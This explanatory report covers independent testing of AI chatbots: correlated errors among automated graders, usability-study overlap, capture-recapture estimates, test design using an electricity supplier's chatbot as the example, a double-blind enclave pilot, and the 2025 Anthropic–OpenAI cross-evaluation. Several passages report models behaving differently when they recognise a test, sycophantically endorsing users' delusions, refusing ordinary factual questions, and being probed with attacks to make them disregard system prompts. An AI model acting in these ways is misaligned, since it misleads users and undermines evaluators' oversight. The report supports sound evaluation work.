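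Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Automated graders also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is a broader form of graders' bias towards their own outputs. The similarity measure covers multiple-choice answers, so it is unclear how similar the models would be when judging the tone of a conversation.

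Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to a panel of automated judges. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong when it differed from their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones.

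The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority verdict from judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. If the supplier's two tests had errors with the same correlation of 0.39 on unacceptable chatbots, two passes would raise the board's probability that the chatbot is acceptable to about 82%, compared with 75% after one pass and 90% after passes on two independent tests.

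People did better than the models on the same material. By Kohli's estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three sets of sentences. This gives the supplier some reason to use human raters for at least one of its two tests. The comparison is rough because it treats the labellers as interchangeable and measures both people and models against the majority view of those same labellers. Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible minority readings, a common problem in judging political slant.

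Mixing developers had limited benefit. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The judges' individual error rates, which choosing a different family did not reduce, accounted for about half of the shared mistakes.

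A second model can still be useful despite these results. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Four of the six were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or habit that the models shared. In one, all four reported a chemical quantity per mole. But Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations.

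The two studies used different models and problems, and they also counted different things. Chen counted every problem that all the models got wrong, whatever answers they gave, while *LLMs as a Jury* counted only cases where the wrong answers matched. Maths problems allow many wrong answers, so models that all fail on the same problem often disagree, which reveals that at least one of them is wrong. A pass-or-fail verdict on a chatbot's reply has only one wrong answer, so two graders who misjudge the same reply will always agree. The reassuring maths result is therefore a poor guide to evaluations of bias or safety.

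Evidence on subjective criteria is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. *aipsy-judge* (2026) examined automated judging of chatbots' psychological safety and found that the judges disagreed in consistent patterns rather than at random. When one judge consistently missed serious failures, averaging its scores with the others' made the combined score more lenient. *aipsy-judge* also cites a study of safety for people with psychosis in which the best single automated judge slightly outperformed a jury, 0.75 to 0.74 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

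Models' confidence does not reliably reveal the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two providers on 46 science questions and found that they were confident about the wrong answers they shared, though the sample was small and the analysis exploratory. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring whether judges tend to miss the same falsehoods and, where the risk is high, checking the claims they accept against outside evidence. Evaluators of a subjective criterion have no such evidence.

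Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave two judges pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they have made a mistake together. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers. The researchers prove that without labels or further assumptions, this check can establish a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum. The supplier could run a similar check by asking graders which of two replies is more slanted and then which is less slanted. Contradictory answers would expose some bad verdicts, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

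### What different teams find

An independent team can list faults as well as confirm a verdict, and even good teams produce different lists, contrary to the usual expectation. The best evidence comes from website usability, where Rolf Molich organised a series of studies called Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE). In each study, professionals separately evaluated the same product and then compared their findings.

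In CUE-2, nine organisations tested Microsoft's Hotmail and reported 310 different problems. Of these, 232 (75%) appeared in only one organisation's report, and just two appeared in six or more. The organisations chose their own methods and tasks, which explains some of the variation. But even on the tasks that most or all of them used, about 70% of the findings were each reported by only one organisation.

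In CUE-4, 17 experienced teams evaluated the booking website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Nine teams watched people use the site, and eight relied on expert review. Together they reported 340 issues, of which 205 (60%) appeared in only one report. The teams rated 61 of those 205 as serious or critical. Only nine issues appeared in more than half of the reports. It made no practical difference whether a team had watched users or relied on expert review.

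CUE-9 removed one obvious explanation for the teams' different findings, that they had watched different users. In 2011, 35 professionals watched the same five half-hour videos of people using the website of the van-rental company U-Haul. They still reported 169 distinct problems, of which 62 (37%) were each reported by only one person. Nobody found more than half of the problems, and most found fewer than a fifth. At one of the two workshops where participants compared notes, 13 of 19 said they had missed critical or serious problems that others in their group had spotted.

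The share of problems reported by only one person was lower than in the earlier studies. With 35 people looking, each problem had more chances of being reported by a second person, so the lower share does not prove that shared evidence leads people to agree more.

The participants' explanations for their differences would apply equally to people reading chatbot transcripts. Some thought an evaluation should serve the customer's interests and others the company's, so they disagreed about a shopping basket that already had items in it. Some reported a problem only if a person in the video visibly struggled, while others also reported anything that looked wrong to them. One task asked users to find the rental office nearest to an address in California, and evaluators who didn't know the area could not easily tell whether the users had succeeded.

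### Findings that only one team reports

A real problem can easily escape most teams, so the supplier's developers have little reason to dismiss a complaint just because only the independent team made it. Suppose each of 17 teams has a 5% chance of noticing a certain fault. The chance that at least one team will report it is 58%, and the chance that exactly one will is 37%. So if the fault is reported at all, it will come from a single team nearly two-thirds of the time. The other teams' failure to report it is weak evidence against the fault unless they tried similar conversations.

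Single reports can still be false alarms. An expert who reads a website or a transcript may predict a difficulty that no user ever has. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, put the rate of false problems at around 50% when experts review early mock-ups screen by screen. They regard a problem found in a user test as real in the sense that at least one person had it, although that person may have been unusual. A practical response is to check the evidence for each finding. One transcript in which the chatbot tells a customer in debt to choose a more expensive tariff proves that this can happen, no matter how many teams missed it, but estimating how often it happens requires more conversations.

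### Objections to the counts

The CUE figures depend on someone deciding when two reports describe the same problem. Lauesen and Musgrove re-examined the roughly 600 reports from CUE-4 and counted 145 distinct problems instead of 340. Of the 145, 54 (37%) appeared in only one report, compared with 60% in the original count.

Many of the decisions could have gone either way. One team reported unreadable black text on a dark green background, and another reported similar text on a different screen. Musgrove counted these as one problem, because a careful developer who learned of either would fix both. Someone who wanted a list of individual repairs could reasonably count two. Other reports proposed a change without stating the problem, or combined two problems in one entry. CUE-9 had the same difficulty, where 55 of the 1,333 individual observations were too unclear to match with anything.

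The organisers of CUE-4 also told teams to report no more than 50 problems. Six teams reported exactly 50 and another reported 49, so these teams probably left some out. If a team dropped a problem that only one other team had reported, that problem counted as unique instead of shared.

The ratings of seriousness are no more reliable. Of the 107 problems that at least two people reported in CUE-9, 42 received both a minor rating and a rating of critical or worse. Each of the 61 serious findings in CUE-4 therefore reflects one team's judgment, and other teams might have disagreed.

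Apparent differences between teams can also be due to luck. Four of the teams that tested users reported a particular CUE-4 problem, compared with only one of the teams that used expert review. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated that this split would occur 16% of the time if five of the 17 teams had found the problem at random. Across all 145 problems, the results were consistent with both kinds of team being equally likely to find any given one.

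Even on the lower count, more than a third of the problems were each reported by only one team, and no problem appeared in all 17 reports. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the main finding, that different teams often report different problems, still holds. Whether it applies to chatbots is a matter of judgement. A website has a fixed set of pages, while a chatbot can receive any message and may answer it differently each time, so two teams testing a chatbot would probably overlap less.

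### Estimating what both teams missed

Evaluators can use the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many problems neither team found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose the supplier's internal team finds 40 problems and the independent team finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The independent team has found 12 of the internal team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all problems, there are about 100 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap (here, 40 × 30 / 12 = 100). Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different problems, which leaves about 42 unseen.

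The estimate of 100 total problems is uncertain, and a standard margin-of-error calculation gives a range of roughly 65 to 130. The estimate also depends heavily on how the teams match their findings. If they decide that four of the 12 shared problems are actually different, it rises to 150. False alarms inflate the estimate. If ten of the internal team's unmatched findings and five of the independent team's are mistakes, removing them lowers it to about 62.

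A more basic difficulty is that the method treats all problems as equally easy to find. Suppose the chatbot has 200 problems, and each team finds 90% of the 20 obvious ones and 10% of the 180 obscure ones. Each team would typically find 36 problems, with 18 in common, and the formula would give a total of 72. The supplier would think that 18 problems remained when the true number was 146. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious problems, so it is weak evidence of how many obscure ones there are.

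Teams that search different areas cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 100 problems, half in replies about bills and half in replies about green levies. The internal team finds 60% of the billing problems and 10% of the levy problems, and the independent team does the reverse. Each finds 35, but only about six appear on both lists, so the formula gives 204, about twice the true number. If the teams had searched entirely separate areas, there would be no overlap and the formula would give no answer.

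Software engineers have studied the method because they face the same problem when several people inspect a document for defects. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, they adopted it in 1992. They have found that it usually underestimates the number of defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. A company with one internal and one independent team has the equivalent of two inspectors, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

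With more teams, better versions become available. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a model that allows some defects to be easier to find than others, together with an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife starts with the number of distinct problems and adds (k − 1)/k for each problem that only one of k teams found, because many such problems suggest that many more remain unfound. For CUE-4 this gives a total of about 533 problems with the original matching and about 196 with Lauesen and Musgrove's, so even with 17 teams the estimate depends heavily on who decides which reports describe the same problem.

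None of these versions can account for problems that neither team could have found. If both of the supplier's teams write only in English and end every conversation after one reply, they will miss any fault that appears only in Polish or only in the tenth message, and the overlap between their lists will not show that they missed it.

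## How an independent team sets up and runs its own test

The electricity supplier learns most from a second test when the two tests' mistakes have different causes. It can make this more likely by controlling what each team knows about the other's work and when they learn it. Both teams must test the same claim about the same chatbot, or their results cannot contradict each other. They should share almost nothing else until both have finished.

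| Step | What the teams share | What they keep apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the claim | One sentence | The internal team's score and definition |
| Choose the team | Who pays, and other business with the company | The internal result, even from firms bidding for the work |
| Fix the configuration | A full record of the system | The messages each team sends to it |
| Write the tests | Nothing beyond the claim | Definitions, test sets and rubrics |
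| Set sizes and thresholds | What the board will do with each outcome | Each team's own threshold |
| Run | News of outages or changes to the system | Replies and verdicts |
| Lock the results | Confirmation that a final file exists | The contents of the file |
| Exchange | Methods, replies, verdicts and discarded items | Customers' personal details and prompts reserved for later tests |

### Stating the claim

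"The chatbot is politically even-handed" is too vague for two teams to be sure they are testing the same claim. A better version is "On our website, the chatbot treats customers who support green levies and customers who oppose them equally well." It names the system and the people, and lets each team decide what "equally well" means. Without an agreed sentence, the independent team might test whether the chatbot gets the facts about levies right, and that result would neither support nor undermine the internal team's 92%.

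Whoever writes the claim to be tested also limits what the test can find. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behaviour arose during training. The supplier's independent team should be free to propose changes to the claim and keep a record of anything it asked to test but could not.

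### Choosing the team

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Measure 1.3 of the framework, as copied in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3*, calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both. It also recommends consulting users, domain experts and affected communities as far as the organisation's risk tolerance requires.

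A company can therefore meet Measure 1.3 without using outside testers. NIST's suggested actions go further and include checking that testers have enough "independence and stature" and enough resources. The OpenAI testers who disliked the sycophantic GPT-4o update lacked stature.

Google's assurance evaluations are an in-house example of independent testing. People outside the model's development team run them with prompts the developers do not see, and share only high-level findings with the developers. This helps prevent the developers from tuning the model to the test, although everyone involved still works for Google.

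The complaints department would be the supplier's cheapest choice to run the test. It reads letters from angry customers all day, and it can test the chatbot with the billing system attached, which an outsider might not be allowed to do. But it may also have absorbed the company's view of which complaints are reasonable. A contractor, a debt charity or a university group is less likely to share that view, though the charity or university group may not have the money to repeat the test when the chatbot changes in six months.

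*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts that last problem as a lack of independence. It defines independent evaluators as those who are free to use their own judgement and report without undue influence, and who are also able to run tests, repeat them and sustain the work. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, the researchers found that teams that controlled a test's design, but not the computers, data, funding and model access behind it, were at most partly independent.

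Adan and colleagues also looked at joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. No document shows that Kenya ran a model. Adan and colleagues accept that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

The independent team would still depend on the developers if it wrote the questions but the developers ran them and sent back the replies. A developer could ask a question again after an embarrassing answer without telling the team. The developers should not choose the team either, because they will tend to pick people whose methods they already trust, and those methods are likely to resemble their own.

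### Evaluators who sell to developers

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the business of evaluating AI is growing, along with doubts about its independence. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may lose it the next contract. Other evaluators have a reason to be harsh, such as firms that also sell filters to block unsafe replies, because every unsafe reply they find helps sell the filters. Rivals and campaign groups can also gain from bad results.

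These interests are not always obvious. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* calls a user-experience test by the company Prolific "vendor-neutral". Prolific has no chatbot in the ranking, but it sells human data for AI development, so the developers it ranks are also potential customers. This is not evidence that the ranking is wrong, but it is a reason to check whether anyone else has evaluated the same models.

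The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It does accept donated credits for using the companies' models, including from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. MINT Research reports that AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Such a rule would weaken an auditor's incentive to please a particular client more than its incentive to stay welcome in the industry.

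The question will matter more from January 2028, when Illinois will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits. Developers may not voluntarily seek outside testing where it would be most useful. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that developers have the least reason to examine those cases. Apollo was writing about assessments of training runs, which it hopes to carry out itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

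At the supplier, the board's audit committee could choose the contractor, set the fee with it before there are any results, and bar it from selling the repairs. The contractor would still want to be hired again, but the people whose work it was judging would not make that decision.

### Fixing the configuration

The supplier next freezes one version of the chatbot and gives both teams a written record of its configuration. Otherwise, the two scores may differ only because an update went live between the tests.

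The frozen copy should include as much of the real product as possible. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to advice from its Singaporean counterpart on testing whole systems rather than models alone, which includes building realistic test environments. A database of invented customers would let both teams test a chatbot that can look up an account, without the privacy problem of using real customer data. After launch, the independent team can also send some of its questions through the public website, as an ordinary customer, to check that the frozen copy behaves like the live product.

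The team also needs to keep its own messages from the developers. If the messages appear in the chat logs that developers read every morning, the developers will learn what is in the test before it ends and may start to fix those particular replies. The supplier can prevent this by giving the team a separate copy of the chatbot whose logs only the team can open.

### Building a different test set

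Each team now defines the claim in its own terms. The internal team compared length, helpfulness and courtesy. The independent team might ask whether customers on each side feel, after reading the reply, that the company took them seriously. If it reused the internal team's definition, it would miss whatever that definition leaves out. With separate definitions, however, the two scores may measure somewhat different things.

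The teams can also write similar prompts by accident. If both ask the same language model to invent customer messages, or both start from the company's list of frequent topics, they will probably overlook the same things. A coordinator who belongs to neither team can ask each where its prompts come from, and direct the independent team to different sources without revealing any prompts.

Transcripts of real customer conversations are a good place to start. Test writers tend to produce tidy messages on a single topic, while real customers misspell words and may mix a question about a bill with a complaint about the government. A random sample of transcripts also lets the team estimate how often a problem occurs among people who use the chat, though it leaves out customers who gave up or telephoned instead. The team has to remove personal details before using the transcripts.

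Complaints are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common they are, because a test set drawn from complaints contains far more problems than ordinary use. Similarly, the red-carpet photographs that exposed the faults in Twitter's image-cropping tool did not show its usual error rate. The team should therefore report results from complaints separately.

People who stand to lose from a bad reply can supply prompts that nobody at the company would think of. Stanford SPIRALS built DelusionEval, a test of sycophancy and delusion, from the chatbot transcripts of 18 users. When the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often, which a test of single messages could not have found. The researchers warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe, and 18 people cannot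 represent everyone who becomes deluded while talking to a chatbot. A few of the supplier's customers who are in arrears could write their own messages and describe the reply they would dread.

Subject experts can also write test prompts. An energy economist knows which statements about levies are in dispute, and a debt adviser knows that people in trouble often begin by asking about something else. But experts' prompts can be too neat, so they work better alongside real messages than in place of them.

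To test other languages, the team should find people who can write new messages in them. Translating the internal team's questions into Polish would test the chatbot's Polish, but the questions would keep the topics and assumptions of whoever wrote the English. Polish customers may have different worries, such as whether a landlord can choose their tariff.

Realistic messages also make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in some of its 2026 audits. A team can also test without prepared prompts. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that put seven applications from five organisations through model testing, red teaming and field testing. The supplier could run a small field test by inviting 30 customers to use the chatbot for an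 afternoon.

### Setting sample sizes and thresholds

The number of conversations the team needs depends on the decision the results will inform. Suppose the board requires a pass rate of at least 90%, and the chatbot's true rate is 92%. A test of 200 pairs would still come out below 90% about one time in eight, purely by chance in which pairs it included. With 1,000 pairs, that would happen about one time in a hundred.

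The team needs a different calculation for rare but serious faults. If the chatbot brushes off one in every 100 customers who mention debt, a test with 50 debt conversations has only about a 40% chance of including such a reply. With 300 conversations, the chance is 95%. The conversations have to be different, because repeating one message 300 times would mostly show how the chatbot handles that message.

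Before testing, each team writes down what score would refute the claim under its own definition, because 90% may be easy to reach on one rubric and hard on another. The board also decides in advance how it will respond to the results. It might launch if both teams support the claim, delay if both reject it, and investigate if they disagree. If the board waits until it has the figures, someone already committed to a launch date may argue that 87% is close enough.

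### Running, locking and exchanging

The two teams run their tests in the same period and do not discuss them while they work. They follow rules they wrote beforehand for handling anything that goes wrong. If the chatbot fails to answer six of 150 messages, for example, a team that decides afterwards whether to count those as failures can move its score by four percentage points.

When a team finishes, it gives the coordinator a single file containing its prompts, replies, verdicts and calculations. If nobody can hold the file safely, the team can instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Either way, the team commits to its result before learning the other result.

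Suppose the supplier skips the lock, and the independent team has provisionally scored the chatbot at 71% when it learns that the internal team gave it 92%. Worried that it has been too strict, the independent team reviews its harshest verdicts, softens some of them and reports 80%. Some of those changes may be right, but nobody reviewed the lenient verdicts, so the teams now seem to agree more than they did, and the board cannot tell by how much.

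In the last step, the two teams exchange files and open them at the same time. Without this exchange, the board could not find out why the teams' numbers differ. A team that finds a mistake after the exchange adds a dated correction and leaves the original in place. The independent team can hold back part of its test set for the next version, since developers can tune a chatbot to any prompt they have seen.

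### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

The supplier can protect the independent team's questions with a separate log and a contract. Protecting them is harder when the evaluator is testing a leading developer's proprietary model. If the evaluator uses the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives the questions in plain text. If the evaluator runs the model itself, it needs the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers guard closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

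On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists its partners as AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's replies.

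The partners ran the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who do not trust each other can use one. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside it. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to before sending in its secrets, which are the weights for one side and the prompts for the other. The test runs after both have approved the code.

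The code may also be secret, and secret code could leak the prompts. In the full design, the secret parts can use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network, so an evaluator can accept code it cannot read.

Trask and colleagues describe several ways the pilot fell short of this design. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts would have taken Google a great deal of engineering, so AVERI had to accept some code that outsiders could not inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. People who rely on enclaves usually assume that the cloud provider and the chipmaker will not collude against a customer. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests.

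AVERI used prompts meant to draw out harmful replies on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Its staff judged the replies and, according to MINT Research, gave Google a confidential report that was mostly qualitative, with some small-scale figures. The Singapore institute tested for harmful content in Singapore's context. The pilot showed that the method can work, but the partners published no score for Gemini, so the public did not learn how safe the model is. Nobody compared the results with those of an internal test, so the pilot did not publicly corroborate any internal findings.

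Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on those exact questions, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't ensure that they are good ones. AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. MLCommons cautions that experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut, that they are not real-world prompts, and that a good result does not mean a model is safe. A developer can also prepare without seeing the questions. MLCommons's *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the kinds of users, the types of hazard and the guidelines for judging replies, so a company could write similar prompts and train its model on them.

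Tests with secret prompts can also rely on a shared definition of a violation. The AILuminate working group, which wrote the criteria for a violation, includes AVERI and, according to MLCommons's list, AI developers such as Amazon and Anthropic. If the group overlooked a type of harm, keeping the prompts secret would not correct the omission. Testing a model inside an enclave also provides little evidence about an app that uses the same model with a different system prompt and extra filters.

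The supplier doesn't need an enclave. The technology added less than 5% to the computing work, and Trask and colleagues found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, which will be easier for companies with less to keep secret.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI exchange of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. The testers were independent of the builders, but the exchange was only a partial example of the procedure. The companies were direct competitors, they did not set out to check a particular claim, and they used existing tests designed mostly for their own models.

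OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Two of the tests measured hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. In the first, the models had to give facts about real people, such as a birth date or a short biography, and one wrong detail made the whole reply count as a hallucination. The second, SimpleQA, used hard questions that each had one short correct answer. The models could decline to answer in both tests but could not look anything up.

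The Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions. They made very few false statements about people, largely because they made few statements at all. OpenAI's o3 declined far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct replies about people, but also more false ones. On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. They differed mainly in how often they guessed, so counting only errors would favour Claude, while counting only correct answers would favour o3.

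Refusal rates on SimpleQA also varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, but Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and Opus 4 declined 62%. Some refusals were unrelated to uncertainty. For example, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married. Opus 4 named it correctly.

Ordinary users would not have encountered the 70% rate. OpenAI turned off web browsing to provoke hallucinations, and says that all the models do extremely well on such questions when they can look things up.

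OpenAI found that Claude refused too much, but Anthropic found that o3 did. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, reports that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of extreme edge cases, while Sonnet 4's was below 1%. OpenAI counted every refusal to answer a factual question, while Anthropic counted refusals of requests that it thought a model should have accepted, so neither result supports or contradicts the other, even though both could be described as "refusal rates".

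To test for sycophancy, Anthropic had automated agents based on Claude hold long conversations with the models. All the models were sycophantic to some degree. In the most worrying cases, they resisted simulated users' delusions, some of them paranoid, but later endorsed them. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Because Anthropic reported one of its own models among the worst, the result is harder to dismiss as an attack on a rival. OpenAI replied that it was already working hard on sycophancy, which implies some agreement, but ChatGPT's users had made the problem famous a few months earlier.

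Both companies openly acknowledged the limits of their tests. In one test, OpenAI tried to persuade models to disregard their system prompts. It gave Claude the same conversations that people had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models. Conversations developed this way target the known weaknesses of one company's models and may miss those of the other's entirely. Claude did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI says is to be expected. The questions in SimpleQA had likewise been chosen to be difficult for ChatGPT.

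Testing every model under the same conditions sometimes put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI mostly left it out. In a test where the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, adding the message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. The comparison therefore understated how well these models would tutor for a customer who used the message.

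Anthropic had the opposite difficulty with unfamiliar models. Most of its tests used a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for its models and may have disadvantaged the reasoning models. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and its scenarios were artificial. OpenAI found that mistakes by its automated grader explained most of an apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one test of resistance to misuse. It warned readers not to treat any of this as an exact comparison.

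OpenAI still thought the exercise worthwhile. Anthropic's tests supported OpenAI's own finding that its reasoning models, such as o3, were generally more robust. They also covered areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. Covering new areas was probably more useful than confirming the earlier finding, since a developer can rerun its own tests whenever it likes.

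The companies have not repeated the exchange. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic said at the time it expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing. In 2026 the two companies discussed a legally binding successor. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), citing The Information, reports that each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Neither could therefore have tested the other's models before launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal.

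Some of this testing has continued without an agreement between companies. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool released after the exchange that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Anyone can use it to run this kind of audit, and Anthropic's own audits in 2026 covered models from six developers. But a tester who works alone loses the other company's help, including its advice on settings and its agreement to relax safeguards that interfere with a test.

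## How raters and automated graders shape the result

The electricity supplier's two teams each need people to judge the chatbot's replies. If the independent team showed the same replies to five debt advisers and then to five of the supplier's shareholders, it might well get two different pass rates. A gap between the teams' scores can therefore come from their choice of judges, and so can a match, if both teams happened to choose similar ones.

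### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies. They agree to accept 90 and to reject two, and each rejects four that the other accepts. Their 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because each rater accepts 94 replies, and they would usually agree even if they handed out the same number of acceptances at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this, much as Goel and colleagues did when they compared models' mistakes:

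κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The probability that both raters accept a reply by chance is 0.94 × 0.94, and that both reject it is 0.06 × 0.06, so pₑ is about 0.887. Kappa is then 0.033/0.113, or about 0.29. A kappa of zero again means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.60, and some insist on 0.80.

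The low kappa reflects a real weakness. Between them, the raters rejected ten replies, but both rejected only two of those, so a supplier looking for bad replies can't rely on either rater. Kappa also depends on how common bad replies are. If each rater had rejected half the replies and they had still disagreed on eight, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. A team that draws its prompts from complaints may therefore report a higher kappa than a team that samples ordinary conversations, even if its raters are no more careful.

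*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. The study used language models to check whether medical chatbots' answers suggested lab tests or specialists. Two of these graders agreed on 97.58% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.000. Hardly any answer contained such a suggestion, so the graders agreed because they marked nearly every answer "no", but they did not pick out the same exceptions.

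The kind of agreement a company reports therefore matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. Their raw agreement on whether a reply was desirable was 71% to 77%, which OpenAI called fair reliability. OpenAI did not report what share of the replies each clinician called desirable, which is needed to calculate kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician had called half the replies desirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each had called 80% of them desirable.

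The same clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their disagreement over one reply in four doesn't necessarily undermine that comparison, because if each clinician judged both models, a strict one would have been strict with both.

### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skip some replies. It can also count a 2 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. The formula is

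α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same reply, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. By the usual convention, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

Alpha can fall below zero when some raters consistently score higher than others, even if they do not see opposite things in the same replies. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had an alpha of −0.203 on how clearly a reply marked the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist averaged 3.8 on this quality and another 2.1. Alpha compares the differences between scores for the same reply with the differences between scores drawn at random. Two scores for the same reply always came from different psychiatrists, while two scores drawn at random sometimes came from the same one and so tended to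 be closer.

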